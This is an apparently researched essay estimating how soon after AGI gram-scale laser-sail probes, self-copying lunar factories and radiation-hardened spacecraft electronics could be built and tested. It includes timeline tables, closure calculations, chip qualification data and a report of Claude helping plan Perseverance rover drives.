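Such a flight could also carry a telescope to the region where the Sun's gravity focuses light from distant planets, which begins about 550 astronomical units from the Sun. The telescope could examine a target planet before anyone sent a probe there. Principium's *Interstellar News* (2026) quotes the writer Paul Gilster, who warns that a mission without such a preview would be "shooting blind". He puts the start of the useful region at around 650 astronomical units, which the same craft would reach in 38 days.

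How long a probe takes to reach cruising speed depends on its propulsion. A sail gets there in 90 seconds, so if one failed, a team could launch another the next day. Daedalus would have to fire its engines for more than three years, and a fault near the end would waste all that time.

A month of flight would leave some questions open, because the craft would have covered only 0.2 per cent of the distance to Alpha Centauri. At that distance, its signal would be about 250,000 times stronger than the same signal sent from Alpha Centauri, so receiving it would not prove that the interstellar link works. Benford calls data return perhaps the greatest challenge.

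#### Dust and gas

The space between the stars contains very little material, but a fast probe would hit a lot of it. If there is one hydrogen atom in every ten cubic centimetres, and dust with 1 per cent of the mass of the gas, each square metre facing forwards would sweep up about 0.07 milligrams of dust on the way to Alpha Centauri. This dust would hit with the energy of about 7 kilograms of TNT. Most of the impacts would be microscopic, and a thin craft could avoid nearly all of them by flying edge-on. The Daedalus design included a 50-tonne beryllium shield and a cloud of particles flying 200 kilometres ahead to break up larger grains.

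Ground tests can determine how interstellar gas would affect a spacecraft. At a tenth of the speed of light, a hydrogen nucleus has an energy of 4.7 million electronvolts, which a small particle accelerator can easily provide, and an intense beam can deliver decades' worth of exposure in much less time. Dust is harder to test because the best dust accelerators reach only about 100 kilometres a second. This is about 1/300 of the flight speed, so each grain carries about 1/90,000 of the energy it would have in a real impact.

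A working laser array would solve much of this problem. Engineers could fire sails carrying shielding samples through dust released in their path and learn the result within minutes. They could also send out 500 probes for 32 days each, which would give about as much total exposure as one probe would get on the whole 44-year journey. This would show how often a single large grain destroys a craft, but not how damage builds up on one craft over the full journey.

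#### Slowing down

A probe that doesn't brake crosses the distance between the Earth and the Sun in 83 minutes. That is enough time for photographs and a few measurements, but a probe must brake to land and build something.

A rocket that has to stop at its destination needs the square of the mass ratio it would need to fly past. Daedalus would weigh about 53,000 tonnes at launch for a 450-tonne payload. To brake with the same kind of engine, it would have to carry a second Daedalus as its payload, and the whole ship would weigh about 6 million tonnes. Braking with a magnetic sail would take much less propellant. The sail is a large superconducting loop whose magnetic field pushes against the thin charged gas between the stars. Nobody has flown one, but engineers could start by testing a small loop in the solar wind. The solar wind flows at only about 400 kilometres a second, so a test at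 realistic speeds would need a fast craft and would take years.

### Could AGI build a laser launcher quickly?

Laser sails best support the forecasts of starships soon after AGI. The sail and the laser array mostly pose problems of design, materials and control, where more thinking would help a lot. AI could search through millions of sail patterns for one that reflects well, stays cool and remains in the beam. It could also write the software that aligns the lasers and corrects for atmospheric turbulence, which takes millions of adjustments a second. Factories could improve the lasers quickly because they are small and identical. Each failed launch would lose only a few grams of hardware.

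Even with a good design, engineers would still have to make 100 million lasers work together. Some problems appear only at full size, such as ground vibration, heat that bends the mountings, and air conditions that vary across the array. The two LIGO observatories, which detect gravitational waves by comparing laser beams, opened in 1999 and didn't reach their design sensitivity until 2005, though each had only one main laser. Ground tests of the sail are also limited. In a one-kilometre vacuum tube, a sail under full acceleration would reach the end in 0.08 seconds, so engineers could observe less than a thousandth of the 90-second push.

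The table below gives rough time estimates for the chain of builds and tests. The fast case assumes plenty of money, robots and factory space. The slow case assumes the full array takes 12 years to build, as the National Ignition Facility did, and six years to align, as LIGO did.

| Step | Fast (years) | Middle (years) | Slow (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make a full-size sail and line up thousands of lasers | 1 | 2 | 4 |
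| Build a small array and push sails in orbit | 1.5 | 3 | 6 |
| Build the full array | 2 | 5 | 12 |
| Align it and bring it to full power | 0.5 | 1.5 | 6 |
| Launch probes until one reports from 550 astronomical units | 0.25 | 0.5 | 2 |
| **Total** | **5.25** | **12** | **30** |

A team could start the full array without waiting for the small one, which would shorten the fast case to under four years. But if the small array then revealed a fault in the lasers, the team might have to replace millions of them. Halving the laser power would halve the stress and heat on the sail, but the array would have to be twice as wide. AGI would be good at finding the best compromise between the width of the array and the strain on the sail.

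Governments could slow this down, because a 100-gigawatt laser could also destroy satellites, and other countries would want to know who controls it. Putting the laser on the far side of the Moon would keep it from pointing at the Earth, and its beam wouldn't have to pass through the atmosphere, but someone would first have to build an industry there.

A reasonable estimate is that a gram-scale probe would reach a tenth of the speed of light about 5 to 15 years after AGI. That is 2 to 10 times faster than the 30 to 50 years that Starshot's participants expected. The "near-light-speed" craft in Cotra's forecast are much further off, because a kilogram moving at 90 per cent of the speed of light has about 260 times as much kinetic energy as one moving at 10 per cent. A probe that weighs several tonnes, or one that can stop, needs either a fusion ship with tens of thousands of tonnes of fuel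 or a laser array as wide as a country. Either would take far more construction in space than anyone has attempted.

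## Industry that copies itself from local materials

A factory that can copy itself could produce very large structures in space from a small start. If every factory makes one copy per round, ten rounds turn one factory into 1,024, and twenty rounds turn it into about a million. The book *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* describes a NASA working group that wanted a million tonnes of solar cells from the Moon. A 100-tonne plant that only made solar cells would produce about 167 tonnes a year and need 6,000 years to finish. If the plant first copied itself once a year for ten years, with every copy doing the same, the 1,024 plants could make all the cells in less than six more years.

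### Three ways to measure closure

To say that a machine copies itself means little without saying what it starts from. NASA's *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (1982), the proceedings of a summer study from 1980, gives the example of a robot that only has to put a fuse into another robot to finish it. That robot reproduces easily because someone else has made nearly everything. Engineers can measure closure, the share that a system supplies for itself, in three ways:

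- **By mass:** the share of a copy's mass that the factory makes from local materials.
- **By parts:** the share of the different kinds of part that the factory can make.
- **By process:** the share of the manufacturing steps that the factory can carry out with tools and chemicals it can also make.

A factory can do well by mass and badly by process. Alex Ellery, an engineer at Carleton University in Canada, points out in *Are self replicating machines feasible* (2016) that full closure requires a factory to make all its parts and also all the tools that make them. Those tools have parts too, so the list keeps growing. A few kinds of item cause most of the trouble:

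- **Chips.** A 100-tonne factory might contain only 50 kilograms of chips. But one of the most advanced machines for printing chips weighs about 150 tonnes, more than the whole factory. Older kinds of chip need lighter equipment, but still a great deal of it.
- **Bearings.** The steel balls in a good bearing are round to within about 0.00025 millimetres, and the machines that grind them need good bearings of their own.
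- **Reagents.** Many processes use acids or carbon. Lunar soil contains only about 100 parts per million of carbon, so a tonne of carbon takes at least 10,000 tonnes of soil. Recycling helps, but a plant that loses 1 per cent of its acid with each use has 37 per cent left after 100 uses.
- **Precision tools.** A gauge has to be more accurate than the parts it checks, so the factory must make new gauges without gradually losing accuracy.

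The NASA study estimated that a first factory could reach 90 to 96 per cent closure if Earth supplied parts such as microelectronics, ball bearings and precision instruments. These parts are light, so a factory could import all of them and still reach 95 per cent closure by mass. Going further can be self-defeating, because a chip plant would add far more mass for the factory to copy than the chips it replaced.

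### How much Earth would have to send

The imports follow from a simple formula:

**imports = (1 − closure by mass) × mass of one factory × number of new copies**

A 100-tonne factory with 95 per cent closure needs 5 tonnes of imports per copy. Ten doublings produce 1,023 new copies, which need about 5,100 tonnes of imports in total. Shipping the same factories whole would take 102,300 tonnes.

| Closure by mass | Imports per copy (tonnes) | Imports for 1,023 copies (tonnes) |
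|---|---|---|
| 70% | 30 | 30,690 |
| 90% | 10 | 10,230 |
| 95% | 5 | 5,115 |
| 99% | 1 | 1,023 |
| 99.9% | 0.1 | 102 |

A limited supply of imported parts can also end exponential growth. Suppose an industry starts with one factory, every factory copies itself once a year, each copy needs 5 tonnes of imported parts, and rockets deliver 1,000 tonnes a year. The number of factories doubles for eight years, to 256. Doubling again in the ninth year would take 1,280 tonnes, so from then on the industry can add only 200 factories a year. Raising closure to 99 per cent would cut imports to 1 tonne per factory. This would allow only two more years of doubling, but the industry could then add 1,000 factories a year.

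For a single large project near Earth, 95 per cent may therefore be enough, but not for a probe that has to copy itself at another star.

### The main designs

Engineers have sketched self-copying machines of very different sizes. The NASA study designed a lunar factory that starts as a 100-tonne seed. *A Self-Reproducing Interstellar Probe* (Freitas, 1980) calculates what a starship would need to copy itself in another solar system. *Affordable, Rapid Bootstrapping of the Space Industry and Solar System Civilization* (Metzger, Muscatello and colleagues, 2013) proposes a lunar industry that starts with simple machines and improves with each generation. *Near-Term Self-replicating Probes* (Borgue and Hein, 2020) presents a small probe that copies only the parts that are easier to make. The most recent of these designs, in *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (Ellery,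 2025), is a lunar factory described as a model for what alien probes might have built.

| Design | Mass sent | Closure by mass | Time per copy | Source of electronics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NASA study | 100 tonnes | 90–96% at first | 1 year | Earth, at first |
| Freitas | 443-tonne seed | 100% | About 1,000 years for the first, then 500 | Made on site |
| Metzger and colleagues | 12 to 41 tonnes | Rises towards 100% | No exact copies | Earth, then made on site |
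| Borgue and Hein | 70 kg, plus parts for the copies | About 70% | Not given | Earth |
| Ellery | 20-tonne modules | Nearly 100% | Not given | Made on site, using simple technology |

#### Growing and copying

The NASA seed would spread outwards in a circle. Some robots would melt lunar soil into basalt slabs for a floor while others dug soil around the edge, and the factory would turn the soil into chemicals, then parts, then machines. Freitas and Zachary (1981) classify this design as growth, in which a machine adds to its own mass, and distinguish it from replication, in which it makes a complete second machine. Growth is easier because the factory can keep using its first computer and gauges, while a separate copy needs its own.

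According to *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, the study chose a starting mass of 100 tonnes partly because NASA could plausibly land that much on the Moon. The figure is therefore weak evidence of how small a working seed could be.

Freitas's 500 years is also an assumption. In his design, a seed takes 500 years to grow into a 346,000-tonne factory on a moon of a giant planet, and the factory takes another 500 years to build a probe. He chose these periods in advance and then calculated how much equipment was needed to meet them, so they are not evidence that copying has to be this slow.

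Freitas's calculation is more useful on materials. The factory would dig 3.9 tonnes of ore a second, about two-thirds of it for molybdenum, which the engine design used heavily. He considered making rare elements in fusion reactors, but the reactors' power supply would have weighed almost seven times as much as the factory. An engine that relied on more common metals would be a much better solution, if those metals could stand the heat. AGI could search for such substitutions very quickly, because most of the work is design.

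#### Starting small

Metzger and colleagues propose a system that does not need a complete factory at the start. In their model, 12 tonnes of equipment, landed over about 20 years, grows into 156 tonnes with 60 humanoid robots. If Earth sends 41 tonnes to support faster manufacturing, the equipment grows to as much as 40,000 tonnes, with 100,000 robots. Landing a little more than three times the mass therefore produces up to about 250 times as much equipment, because even a small gain in speed compounds over several generations. In a later paper, *Space Development and Space Science Together, an Historic Opportunity* (2016), Metzger expects the whole process to take several decades.

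Borgue and Hein's design for a self-copying probe shows how little launch mass partial copying can save. A conventional probe with the same instruments would weigh 25 kilograms. The self-copying one weighs 70 kilograms because it carries mining and printing equipment, and 30 per cent of each copy, or 21 kilograms, still comes from Earth. Each copy saves only 4 kilograms, so the probe needs to make about 17 copies to offset its own launch mass. The paper's mass table, however, puts the imported parts at 23 kilograms, which cuts the saving to 2 kilograms and raises the number of copies needed to 35.

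#### Doing without chips

Ellery tries to reach full closure by choosing technology simple enough to make from lunar rock and meteorite metal. The highlands supply aluminium and silicon, the dark plains supply iron and titanium, and the factory recycles its reagents. In *How to Build a Biological Machine Using Engineering Materials and Methods*, Ellery (2020) calls 3D-printed electric motors the key to the project, since motors drive nearly every other machine.

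Ellery would use vacuum tubes and printed circuits for the electronics. Tubes remove the need for a chip plant, but they are bulky. ENIAC, a 1940s computer with about 18,000 tubes, weighed 27 tonnes, more than one of Ellery's modules. Such a factory could not run AGI on computers it had made itself. This may not matter on the Moon, because an AI on Earth could direct the work with a round-trip delay of about 2.6 seconds.

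Each 20-tonne module also needs 2 megawatts of power, which would take a square of solar panels 100 metres on each side. At 2 kilograms per square metre, the panels would weigh as much as the module. Ellery prefers fission reactors made from lunar materials, which would keep running through the Moon's two-week night but would add many more parts to copy.

### What engineers have demonstrated

| Step | On Earth | In space |
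|---|---|---|
| Oxygen from soil | NASA scientists extracted it from Apollo samples in the 1990s, and from simulated soil in a vacuum chamber in 2023 | Not yet; NASA's MOXIE made 122 grams from Martian air between 2021 and 2023 |
| Metals | A Glasgow group removed 96% of the oxygen from simulated soil, which left mixed metals | Microbes leached rare earth elements from basalt on the International Space Station in 2019 |
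| Silicon | Blue Origin announced solar cells made from simulated soil in 2023 | Not yet |
| Metal parts | Routine | A European printer made its first metal part on the space station in 2024, from wire sent from Earth |
| Copying a whole machine | The RepRap printer made the plastic parts for a copy of itself in 2008 | Not yet |

The best results are for bulk materials. In the Glasgow experiment, an electric current took 50 hours to pull the oxygen out of the soil, which sat in molten salt at 950 °C. Blue Origin says its process yields silicon more than 99.999 per cent pure. Ellery cites two experiments from 2024 that extracted silica, alumina and aluminium from simulated highland soil.

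No mission has yet made metal, silicon or oxygen from soil on the Moon. Conditions there may cause new problems. In weak gravity, for example, the gas bubbles produced by electrolysis rise more slowly and tend to stick to the electrodes. This made one kind of electrolysis about 11 per cent less efficient on aircraft flights that briefly reproduced lunar gravity.

The demonstrations of copying are much weaker. People assembled the second RepRap and bought its motors, chips and metal rods. No machine has made a working copy of itself from raw rock, even on Earth with people helping.

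Ellery's *Self replicating probes in SETI* (2022) calls the technology "under development and imminent", but engineers have had similar hopes since at least the 1970s. Freitas and Zachary describe a Japanese study from that decade that set the goal of a self-reproducing factory with a crew of ten. They also report that Fanuc was about to open a plant with 100 staff where robots would make robots. Robots have made robots ever since, but from parts and materials that other factories supply.

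### Why one copy proves too little

To count as mature, a factory must make a copy that can itself make a working copy, because a copy may look finished but be unable to make another. If each copy takes T years, testing g generations takes at least g × T years, even if many factories work in parallel. Two generations at one year each take two years, and five at three years each take 15.

Some physical processes limit how short T can be. Ellery's plan includes quartz crystals that take 40 to 80 days to grow, no matter how many furnaces the factory has.

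Engineers also have to run several generations because errors can build up. *Copying versus self-construction in cellular automata* (2026) presents a mathematical model in which a self-copying machine's offspring inherit changes to its instructions but not to the machinery that carries them out. Instructions are fairly easy to protect, since a computer can compare every copy with the original.

Real machinery is harder to protect, because a worn machine can make a faulty one. Suppose a bearing works only if its size is within 10 micrometres (thousandths of a millimetre) of the design, and each factory makes its gauges 3 micrometres larger than the ones it inherited. Bearings from the first three generations are off by 3, 6 and 9 micrometres and work normally. Those from the fourth are off by 12 and jam. A test that stopped after two generations would miss the fault.

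Ellery's answer is precise measurement and calibration. For example, a factory could check its gauges against the wavelength of a laser, which doesn't drift from one generation to the next. He would also use error-correcting codes for the instructions and limit the number of generations.

Engineers could test much of this in pieces and on Earth:

- **Short loops.** A set of machine tools might copy itself in a week, so engineers could run 50 generations of tools in a year and watch for drift.
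- **Worn parents.** They could build a factory from parts that are only just within tolerance and see whether it still makes good copies. This imitates a late generation without waiting for one.
- **Separate processes.** Smelting, casting and motor-making could each run for months in vacuum chambers full of simulated dust.

These tests would catch most simple faults, but they would be less likely to catch a problem that involves the whole factory, such as dust from the mine slowly ruining the solar panels that power the smelter.

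### Can robots do the work?

A self-copying factory also needs machines that can replace human hands and keep working for years. Cotra and Lee disagree about how soon these will exist. Counting from 2026, Cotra's median forecast for when industry will need no people is ten years or less, and Lee's is 50. If AGI arrives within ten years, industry would reach that point less than ten years after AGI on Cotra's forecast and at least 40 years after it on Lee's. Lee also gives a 10 or 20 per cent chance that industry will always need people.

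#### Hands

In Cotra and Lee's debate, Lee argues that robots are much worse than people at handling objects. A human hand has a huge number of touch sensors and can apply just enough force to lift something without crushing it. Robots find this harder than dancing. Cotra asks whether a company could build an excellent hand for $100 million, or whether nobody knows how.

Lee suggests that cheap, reliable robots with poor hands could do most jobs if engineers redesigned other machines to suit them, for instance with bigger knobs. This would be expensive across the existing economy, but the designers of a lunar factory could do it from the start. Poor hands are therefore less of an obstacle there than in Lee's forecast.

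#### Durability and repair

Cotra notes that companies already make thousands or tens of thousands of humanoid robots a year, and suggests extrapolating from current output if it doubles annually. If output started at 10,000 a year, total production would reach ten million in about nine years and 100 million in about 13. Lee accepts that costs fall predictably once mass production begins, but says a robot is of little use if its elbow motor wears out after a week.

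His objection is even stronger for a factory that has to copy itself, because replacing worn-out machines uses output that could otherwise go into the copy. A 100-tonne factory might make 100 tonnes of equipment a year. If its machines last ten years on average, it uses 10 tonnes a year for replacements and needs 1.1 years to make a copy. If they last two years, a copy takes two years. If they last one year, replacements use all of the output and the factory never makes a copy.

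#### Tacit knowledge

Lee imagines that everyone in the semiconductor industry disappears but the machines and textbooks remain. He thinks restarting production could take decades, because thousands of workers know things about particular machines that nobody has written down. Cotra replies that companies would already have trained AI on this work, because automating it is profitable. Cotra also argues that a sufficiently general AI could read the textbooks, do the job badly at first, and improve by trial and error.

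Cotra's second reply is persuasive for AGI, but trial and error takes time when each trial is a production run. A lunar factory that imports its chips avoids Lee's hardest example, chipmaking. But nobody has smelted metal on the Moon, so AGI would have to gain all its practical experience of that there.

Lee also expects robots to do 95 to 99 per cent of many jobs and people to do the rest. His example is a mine in Chile that needs someone on site for the few tasks its machines can't do. Having someone there is a minor expense on Earth, but on the Moon the nearest person may be 384,000 kilometres away.

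### How long after AGI?

The table below estimates the longest chain of builds and tests for a 95 per cent closed factory on the Moon. The fast case uses the one-year copying time from the NASA study, and the slow case assumes five years per copy.

| Step | Fast (years) | Middle (years) | Slow (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make all the processes work together on Earth | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Run a pilot plant on the Moon | 1 | 3 | 6 |
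| Deliver the full factory and start it | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Build the first copy | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Wait for the copy to build another | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| **Total** | **5** | **11** | **25** |

The fast case is unlikely because everything has to work the first time. If the first copy could not reproduce, the engineers would have to change the design and repeat both copying rounds, which would raise the fast total to at least seven years. All three cases assume that rockets can land 100 tonnes on the Moon soon after AGI.

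A reasonable estimate is 7 to 20 years. That is perhaps 2 to 5 times faster than the several decades Metzger expected even with rapid progress in robotics. A factory with full closure would take longer, because it would have to make its own electronics and pass the same tests again.

### Biological and nanoscale routes

The estimate would be much too long if AGI found a way to build with living cells or machines of a similar size. Small things can copy themselves quickly, partly because their large surface area relative to their volume lets them take in material faster. Some bacteria double in 20 minutes. One gram of material that doubled every day would reach 100 tonnes in 27 days. At that rate, a test over five generations would take less than a week.

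Cotra imagines a separate path to self-sufficient AI, in which superintelligent systems direct laboratory work until they have tiny, partly biological machines that reproduce. She finds it hard to give this a very low probability. Lee doesn't rule it out, but thinks it might need a new kind of technology that takes decades to develop. He compares it to flight, where aeroplanes outdo birds in some ways, but engineers are nowhere near building a machine that is as efficient as a bird and can land on a branch.

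According to Centauri Dreams, Freitas later proposed self-copying probes the size of sewing needles, which would use nanotechnology to build what they needed on arrival. Ellery mentions proposals for self-copying probes a tenth of a millimetre across, and others that weigh less than a billionth of a gram, but he thinks large machines are more feasible with present abilities.

Known cells need liquid water and air pressure, so on the Moon they would have to grow in tanks. About half the dry mass of a bacterium is carbon, so growing 100 tonnes of dry bacteria would take all the carbon in roughly 500,000 tonnes of lunar soil. Carbon-rich asteroids would be a better source.

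Besides copying itself quickly, a useful factory has to make things very different from itself. Some bacteria grow magnetic crystals inside their cells, but nobody has engineered a cell that can build a furnace or a computer. AGI could try many more designs than human biologists can, and experiments with fast-growing cells give results within days. Biology is therefore the most plausible route to self-copying industry within a few years of AGI, although there is too little evidence to say how likely that is.

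## Radiation-tolerant electronics and autonomy

An interstellar probe's electronics must survive decades of radiation without spare parts from Earth, and its software must handle faults years before anyone on Earth learns of them. A factory on the Moon, by contrast, can get advice from Earth within seconds and a spare part within weeks.

### Three kinds of damage

| Damage | What happens | Worst affected | Main defences |
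|---|---|---|---|
| Accumulated dose | Charge collects in a chip's insulating layers until transistors leak or stop switching | Power regulators, some memory | Shielding, thinner insulators, spare parts |
| Displaced atoms | Particles knock atoms out of place in a crystal | Solar cells, camera sensors | Shielding, oversized solar panels |
| Single-particle effects | One particle leaves a trail of charge in a circuit | Memory, processors | Error correction, duplicate circuits, fast power switches |

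Engineers measure radiation dose in rads. One rad is a hundredth of a joule absorbed per kilogram of material. Satellite electronics behind ten millimetres of aluminium receive about 150 rads a year in low Earth orbit.

Damage from radiation dose and displaced atoms builds up slowly, but a single particle can cause a fault on the first day of a mission. Move the Needle's *Indiana University and imec to test chips for space radiation* (2026) describes the mildest case, in which the particle changes a stored 0 to a 1 and the machine keeps running with the wrong information. In one of the worst cases, called latch-up, the particle starts a short circuit that can burn out the chip unless something cuts the power.

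### Defences

Shielding works well against slow particles but badly against fast ones. A proton with 67 million electronvolts of energy stops after 18 millimetres of aluminium, while a cosmic-ray proton with a billion electronvolts can pass through more than a metre.

For a probe travelling at a tenth of the speed of light, interstellar gas also acts as a particle beam. If the gas contains one hydrogen atom per ten cubic centimetres, an unshielded chip facing forwards would receive about 300 rads a second, or 100,000 rads in under six minutes. A quarter of a millimetre of aluminium stops these particles because they are slower than typical cosmic rays. Cosmic rays would add only 10 to 20 rads a year, so over 50 years accumulated dose is a smaller problem for a shielded interstellar probe than single-particle effects and ordinary wear.

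Designers deal with single-particle effects mostly inside the chip. A common error-correcting code can repair one wrong bit in each word of memory, but it can only detect two, not repair them. So the computer "scrubs" the memory, reading and repairing every word before a second particle hits the same one. In a memory of a billion words, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a hit per day, about 67 words would have two hits after a year without scrubbing. With daily scrubbing, this would happen to one word about every five and a half years.

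Processors need other protection because their contents change constantly. The new processor that NASA (2024) describes can run the same instructions on two cores and compare the results every clock cycle. If the results differ, both cores stop before writing a wrong one to memory. Comparing two results doesn't show which is wrong, but with three cores, the processor can use the result that at least two of them produce. Logic can also be designed to tolerate flipped bits on an ordinary manufacturing process, as in LEON2-FT, a European chip described in ESA's *Microprocessors*.

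A spacecraft needs spare parts to survive permanent failures. If a computer has a 1 per cent chance of failing each year, it has a 61 per cent chance of lasting 50 years. With three computers, the chance that at least one lasts is 94 per cent, and with five it is 99 per cent. However, a shared design fault could stop all of them at once.

### Why space processors are old

NASA's Perseverance rover landed on Mars in 2021 with a RAD750 processor, whose core design dates from the mid-1990s. Apple used the same basic processor design in desktop computers it sold in 1998. The chipmaker Microchip (2024) notes that the industry considered NASA's earlier space processor trail-blazing when it appeared two decades earlier.

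The lag is partly technical, because hardened circuits take up more space and often run more slowly, but much of it is commercial. Few customers buy space processors, so a manufacturer can't spread the cost of a new design over millions of sales. Mission managers also prefer chips that have already flown, and they usually choose them years before launch. AGI would make new designs much cheaper, but managers would still want evidence that a new chip works.

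Microchip is making NASA's replacement, the High-Performance Spaceflight Computing processor (HPSC). *Hello Universe* (2026), from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, reports that early tests indicate 500 times the performance of today's radiation-hardened chips. That figure depends heavily on the test. *NASA High Performance Spaceflight Computing (HPSC) Overview* (Powell, 2025) lists a 70-fold gain over the RAD750 on a simple benchmark and a gain of more than 1,300-fold over a newer European chip on another.

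The lag is also shrinking. *Intel's new space-grade Starfire chip is a Panther Lake SoC* (James, 2026) describes a space chip made with Intel's 18A process, which Intel also uses for its current laptop processors. Starfire can do up to 75 trillion simple AI operations a second, compared with 2 trillion for HPSC.

### How engineers qualify a chip

Qualification is the set of tests a chip must pass before a mission can rely on it. The times below are typical, except those from HPSC.

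| Step | Time |
|---|---|
| Design | About three years for HPSC |
| Fabrication and packaging | Several months |
| Heat, shock and performance tests | Several months |
| Accumulated-dose test | Minutes at a high dose rate, months at a low one |
| Heavy-ion tests | Days of beam time, often after months of waiting |
| Burn-in, which exposes weak chips by running them hot | 10 days |
| Life test on a sample of chips | 6 weeks |
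| Trial flight | A year or more |

NASA chose Microchip to develop its HPSC chip in August 2022. The Brighter Side's *NASA's HPSC chip transforms how spacecraft navigate, land, and explore* reports that the design went to the factory in mid-2025 and that the first chips arrived later that year. JPL began testing them in February 2026. Space-qualified chips were due by the end of 2025 under Powell's roadmap, but qualification was still unfinished in late October 2026.

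The chip has done well in tests so far. EconoTimes' *Microchip Reports 200-krad TID Result for Spaceflight Processor* says it kept working to 200 kilorads of radiation, twice its official rating. It also survived ions that deposit more than twice as much energy along their path as an iron nucleus can, and iron is the heaviest common particle in cosmic rays. Its fault-management section never needed an external reset.

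#### Why some dose tests take months

A radiation dose test can take less than three minutes. Texas Instruments' *F28377D-SEP Total Ionizing Dose (TID) Report* (2025) gives a dose rate of 183 rads a second, which delivers 30 kilorads in that time. All 20 chips tested passed, but with a sample that small, the failure rate for such chips could still be as high as 14 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence.

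Some parts, mainly older types of amplifier and power regulator, fail at a lower total dose when it arrives slowly. In a fast test, so much charge appears at once that its own electric field slows its movement through the insulator. At a low dose rate, more of the charge can reach the edge of the silicon, where it does more harm. Engineers therefore test these parts at about 0.01 rads a second:

**100,000 rads ÷ 0.01 rads per second = 10 million seconds, or 116 days**

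If the first two designs fail and the third passes, exposure alone takes 347 days, even though the test delivers the dose about 2,000 times faster than it would arrive in low Earth orbit.

AGI could test many designs at once, so that a second round is rarely necessary. Heating a part during exposure can also reproduce the slow damage at a higher dose rate. At 0.5 rads a second, the test would take 2.3 days, but engineers first have to check that heating works for that type of part. Parts for a probe expected to receive only 1,000 rads could qualify with a much shorter test. The full 116-day test matters more for machines near Jupiter, where radiation is intense.

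#### The shortage of beam time

Heavy-ion tests need a large accelerator, and few are suitable. NASA's engineers mainly use four American sites: Texas A&M, Berkeley, Michigan State and Brookhaven. In 2018 a National Academies committee warned that demand was outgrowing these ageing facilities, many of which also serve physicists or cancer patients.

New testing capacity is arriving slowly. Michigan State has been refurbishing a 1980s cyclotron, a circular accelerator, for chip tests. In Romania, SPACERAD has built a proton test station for small-satellite parts and written a procedure that other laboratories can reuse. The partnership between Indiana University and the Belgian research centre imec, announced in October, gives radiation specialists useful access to advanced chips but doesn't add heavy-ion beam time.

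AGI could make better use of scarce accelerator beam time by choosing the most informative tests. It could also find weak spots beforehand with pulsed lasers, which imitate particle strikes and fit in an ordinary laboratory. But metal wiring blocks the laser light, so the final design still needs beam testing, and a new accelerator takes years to build.

### Commercial AI chips in orbit

Companies that want data centres in space are now testing ordinary AI chips, which are far more powerful than radiation-hardened ones. *Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design* (Agüera y Arcas, Beals and colleagues, 2025) reports the most detailed results. The team exposed Google's Trillium TPU, a chip for training and running AI models, to a proton beam in California while the chip was operating.

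The chip's memory began to show irregularities after 2 kilorads, almost three times the dose expected over five years in orbit. Everything else worked up to 15 kilorads, which would take a century to accumulate at that rate, though only one chip was tested to that level. At its highest intensity, the beam delivered 15 kilorads in 15 minutes.

Errors were much more frequent than permanent damage. The table scales the measured rates to one chip and its host computer receiving 150 rads a year.

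| Event | Average dose per event | Expected rate in orbit |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong result without any warning | 17 rads | 9 a year |
| Memory error too large to correct | 44 rads | 3 a year |
| Crash caused by the host's memory | 400 rads | One in 2.7 years |
| Crash caused by the host's processor | 450 rads | One in 3 years |
| Crash of the TPU itself | 5,000 rads | One in 33 years |

If a chip answers one question a second, about one answer in three million will be silently wrong, which is acceptable for most purposes. Training a large model is more difficult because a cluster of 10,000 chips would make a silent error every six minutes, and one wrong number can spread through the whole calculation. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues say this needs more study.

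Their beam also contained only protons. In deep space, without the Earth's magnetic field to deflect them, heavier nuclei do much of the harm. Makers of smaller AI chips have begun to test for this. *NASA Testing Confirms EdgeCortix SAKURA-II Radiation Resilience* (Cox, 2026) reports EdgeCortix's claim that NASA's heavy-ion tests show its chip is suitable for use as far out as the Moon. However, *Space AI* (2025) reports that Nvidia's small Jetson Nano computer kept running under a moderate dose but lost performance.

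#### The first flights

Starcloud launched an Nvidia H100 AI chip in November 2025. *Space-CIM* (2026) calls it the first H100 used in space and says it trained a small language model. On 1 October 2026, Beals announced Google's first test satellite in *Our Project Suncatcher prototype satellite is in orbit* (2026). Before launch, engineers shook the satellite along three axes to imitate the rocket's vibrations (Rojas, 2026, *Google tests AI chips in orbit with Project Suncatcher satellite*).

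NPR's *Google launches Project Suncatcher, a step towards AI data centers in space* (2026) reports that the satellite's four TPUs can run for only 15 minutes at a time because they get too hot. Google hopes to operate them for a year. If they ran once per orbit and the beam test was accurate, they would make about five silent errors in that time. Five errors would be enough to reveal a gross mistake in the forecast, but too few to show whether the true rate is half or double what Google expects. Testing a hundred chips over the same year would give a much more precise estimate.

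*AI Infrastructure in Space* (2026) recommends combining hardened and commercial chips. A probe could use a small hardened computer to control power, steering and recovery, and a commercial chip for difficult computations. If the commercial chip crashed or gave an absurd answer, the hardened computer would restart it.

### What spacecraft decide for themselves

Spacecraft make many quick decisions on their own, mostly when a signal from Earth would arrive too late. In 2022 NASA's DART probe steered itself for the last four hours before it hit a small asteroid. The Perseverance rover compared camera images with a stored map to avoid hazards as it landed. It also chooses some of the rocks it examines and has navigated itself for about 90 per cent of its driving. People still choose its destinations and check its health.

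They also handle most unexpected faults. A spacecraft that detects a serious problem usually enters safe mode, shutting down everything inessential and waiting for instructions. Space Daily's *A NASA processor now being tested at JPL* (2026) notes that a message from Mars and its reply can take 44 minutes. From Alpha Centauri, the same exchange would take almost nine years.

The repair of Voyager 1 shows how much time an onboard AI could save. In November 2023 the probe began sending unreadable data from 24 billion kilometres away. Engineers traced the fault to one memory chip, moved the affected software elsewhere and got readable data back after five months. Each exchange with the probe took 45 hours, so a diagnosis with only ten exchanges would have taken 19 days, while an AI on board could have run the same tests in minutes.

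Language models have begun to help plan rover drives, though the models run on Earth. In December 2025 JPL used Anthropic's Claude to plan two drives for Perseverance. The model analysed images from orbit, marked rocks and sand, and chose a series of points for the rover to follow. Engineers checked the commands on a simulated rover. They had to make a few small changes, partly because images taken on the Martian surface showed sand ripples that the model hadn't detected. Perseverance then drove 210 metres on one day and 246 metres two days later.

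Perseverance's processor is far too slow to run such a model. NASA expects HPSC to let rovers drive faster and compare the terrain with maps as they go. HPSC also has built-in responses to hundreds of kinds of fault, but an interstellar probe would need to diagnose faults that its designers hadn't anticipated.

### Faults that simulation misses

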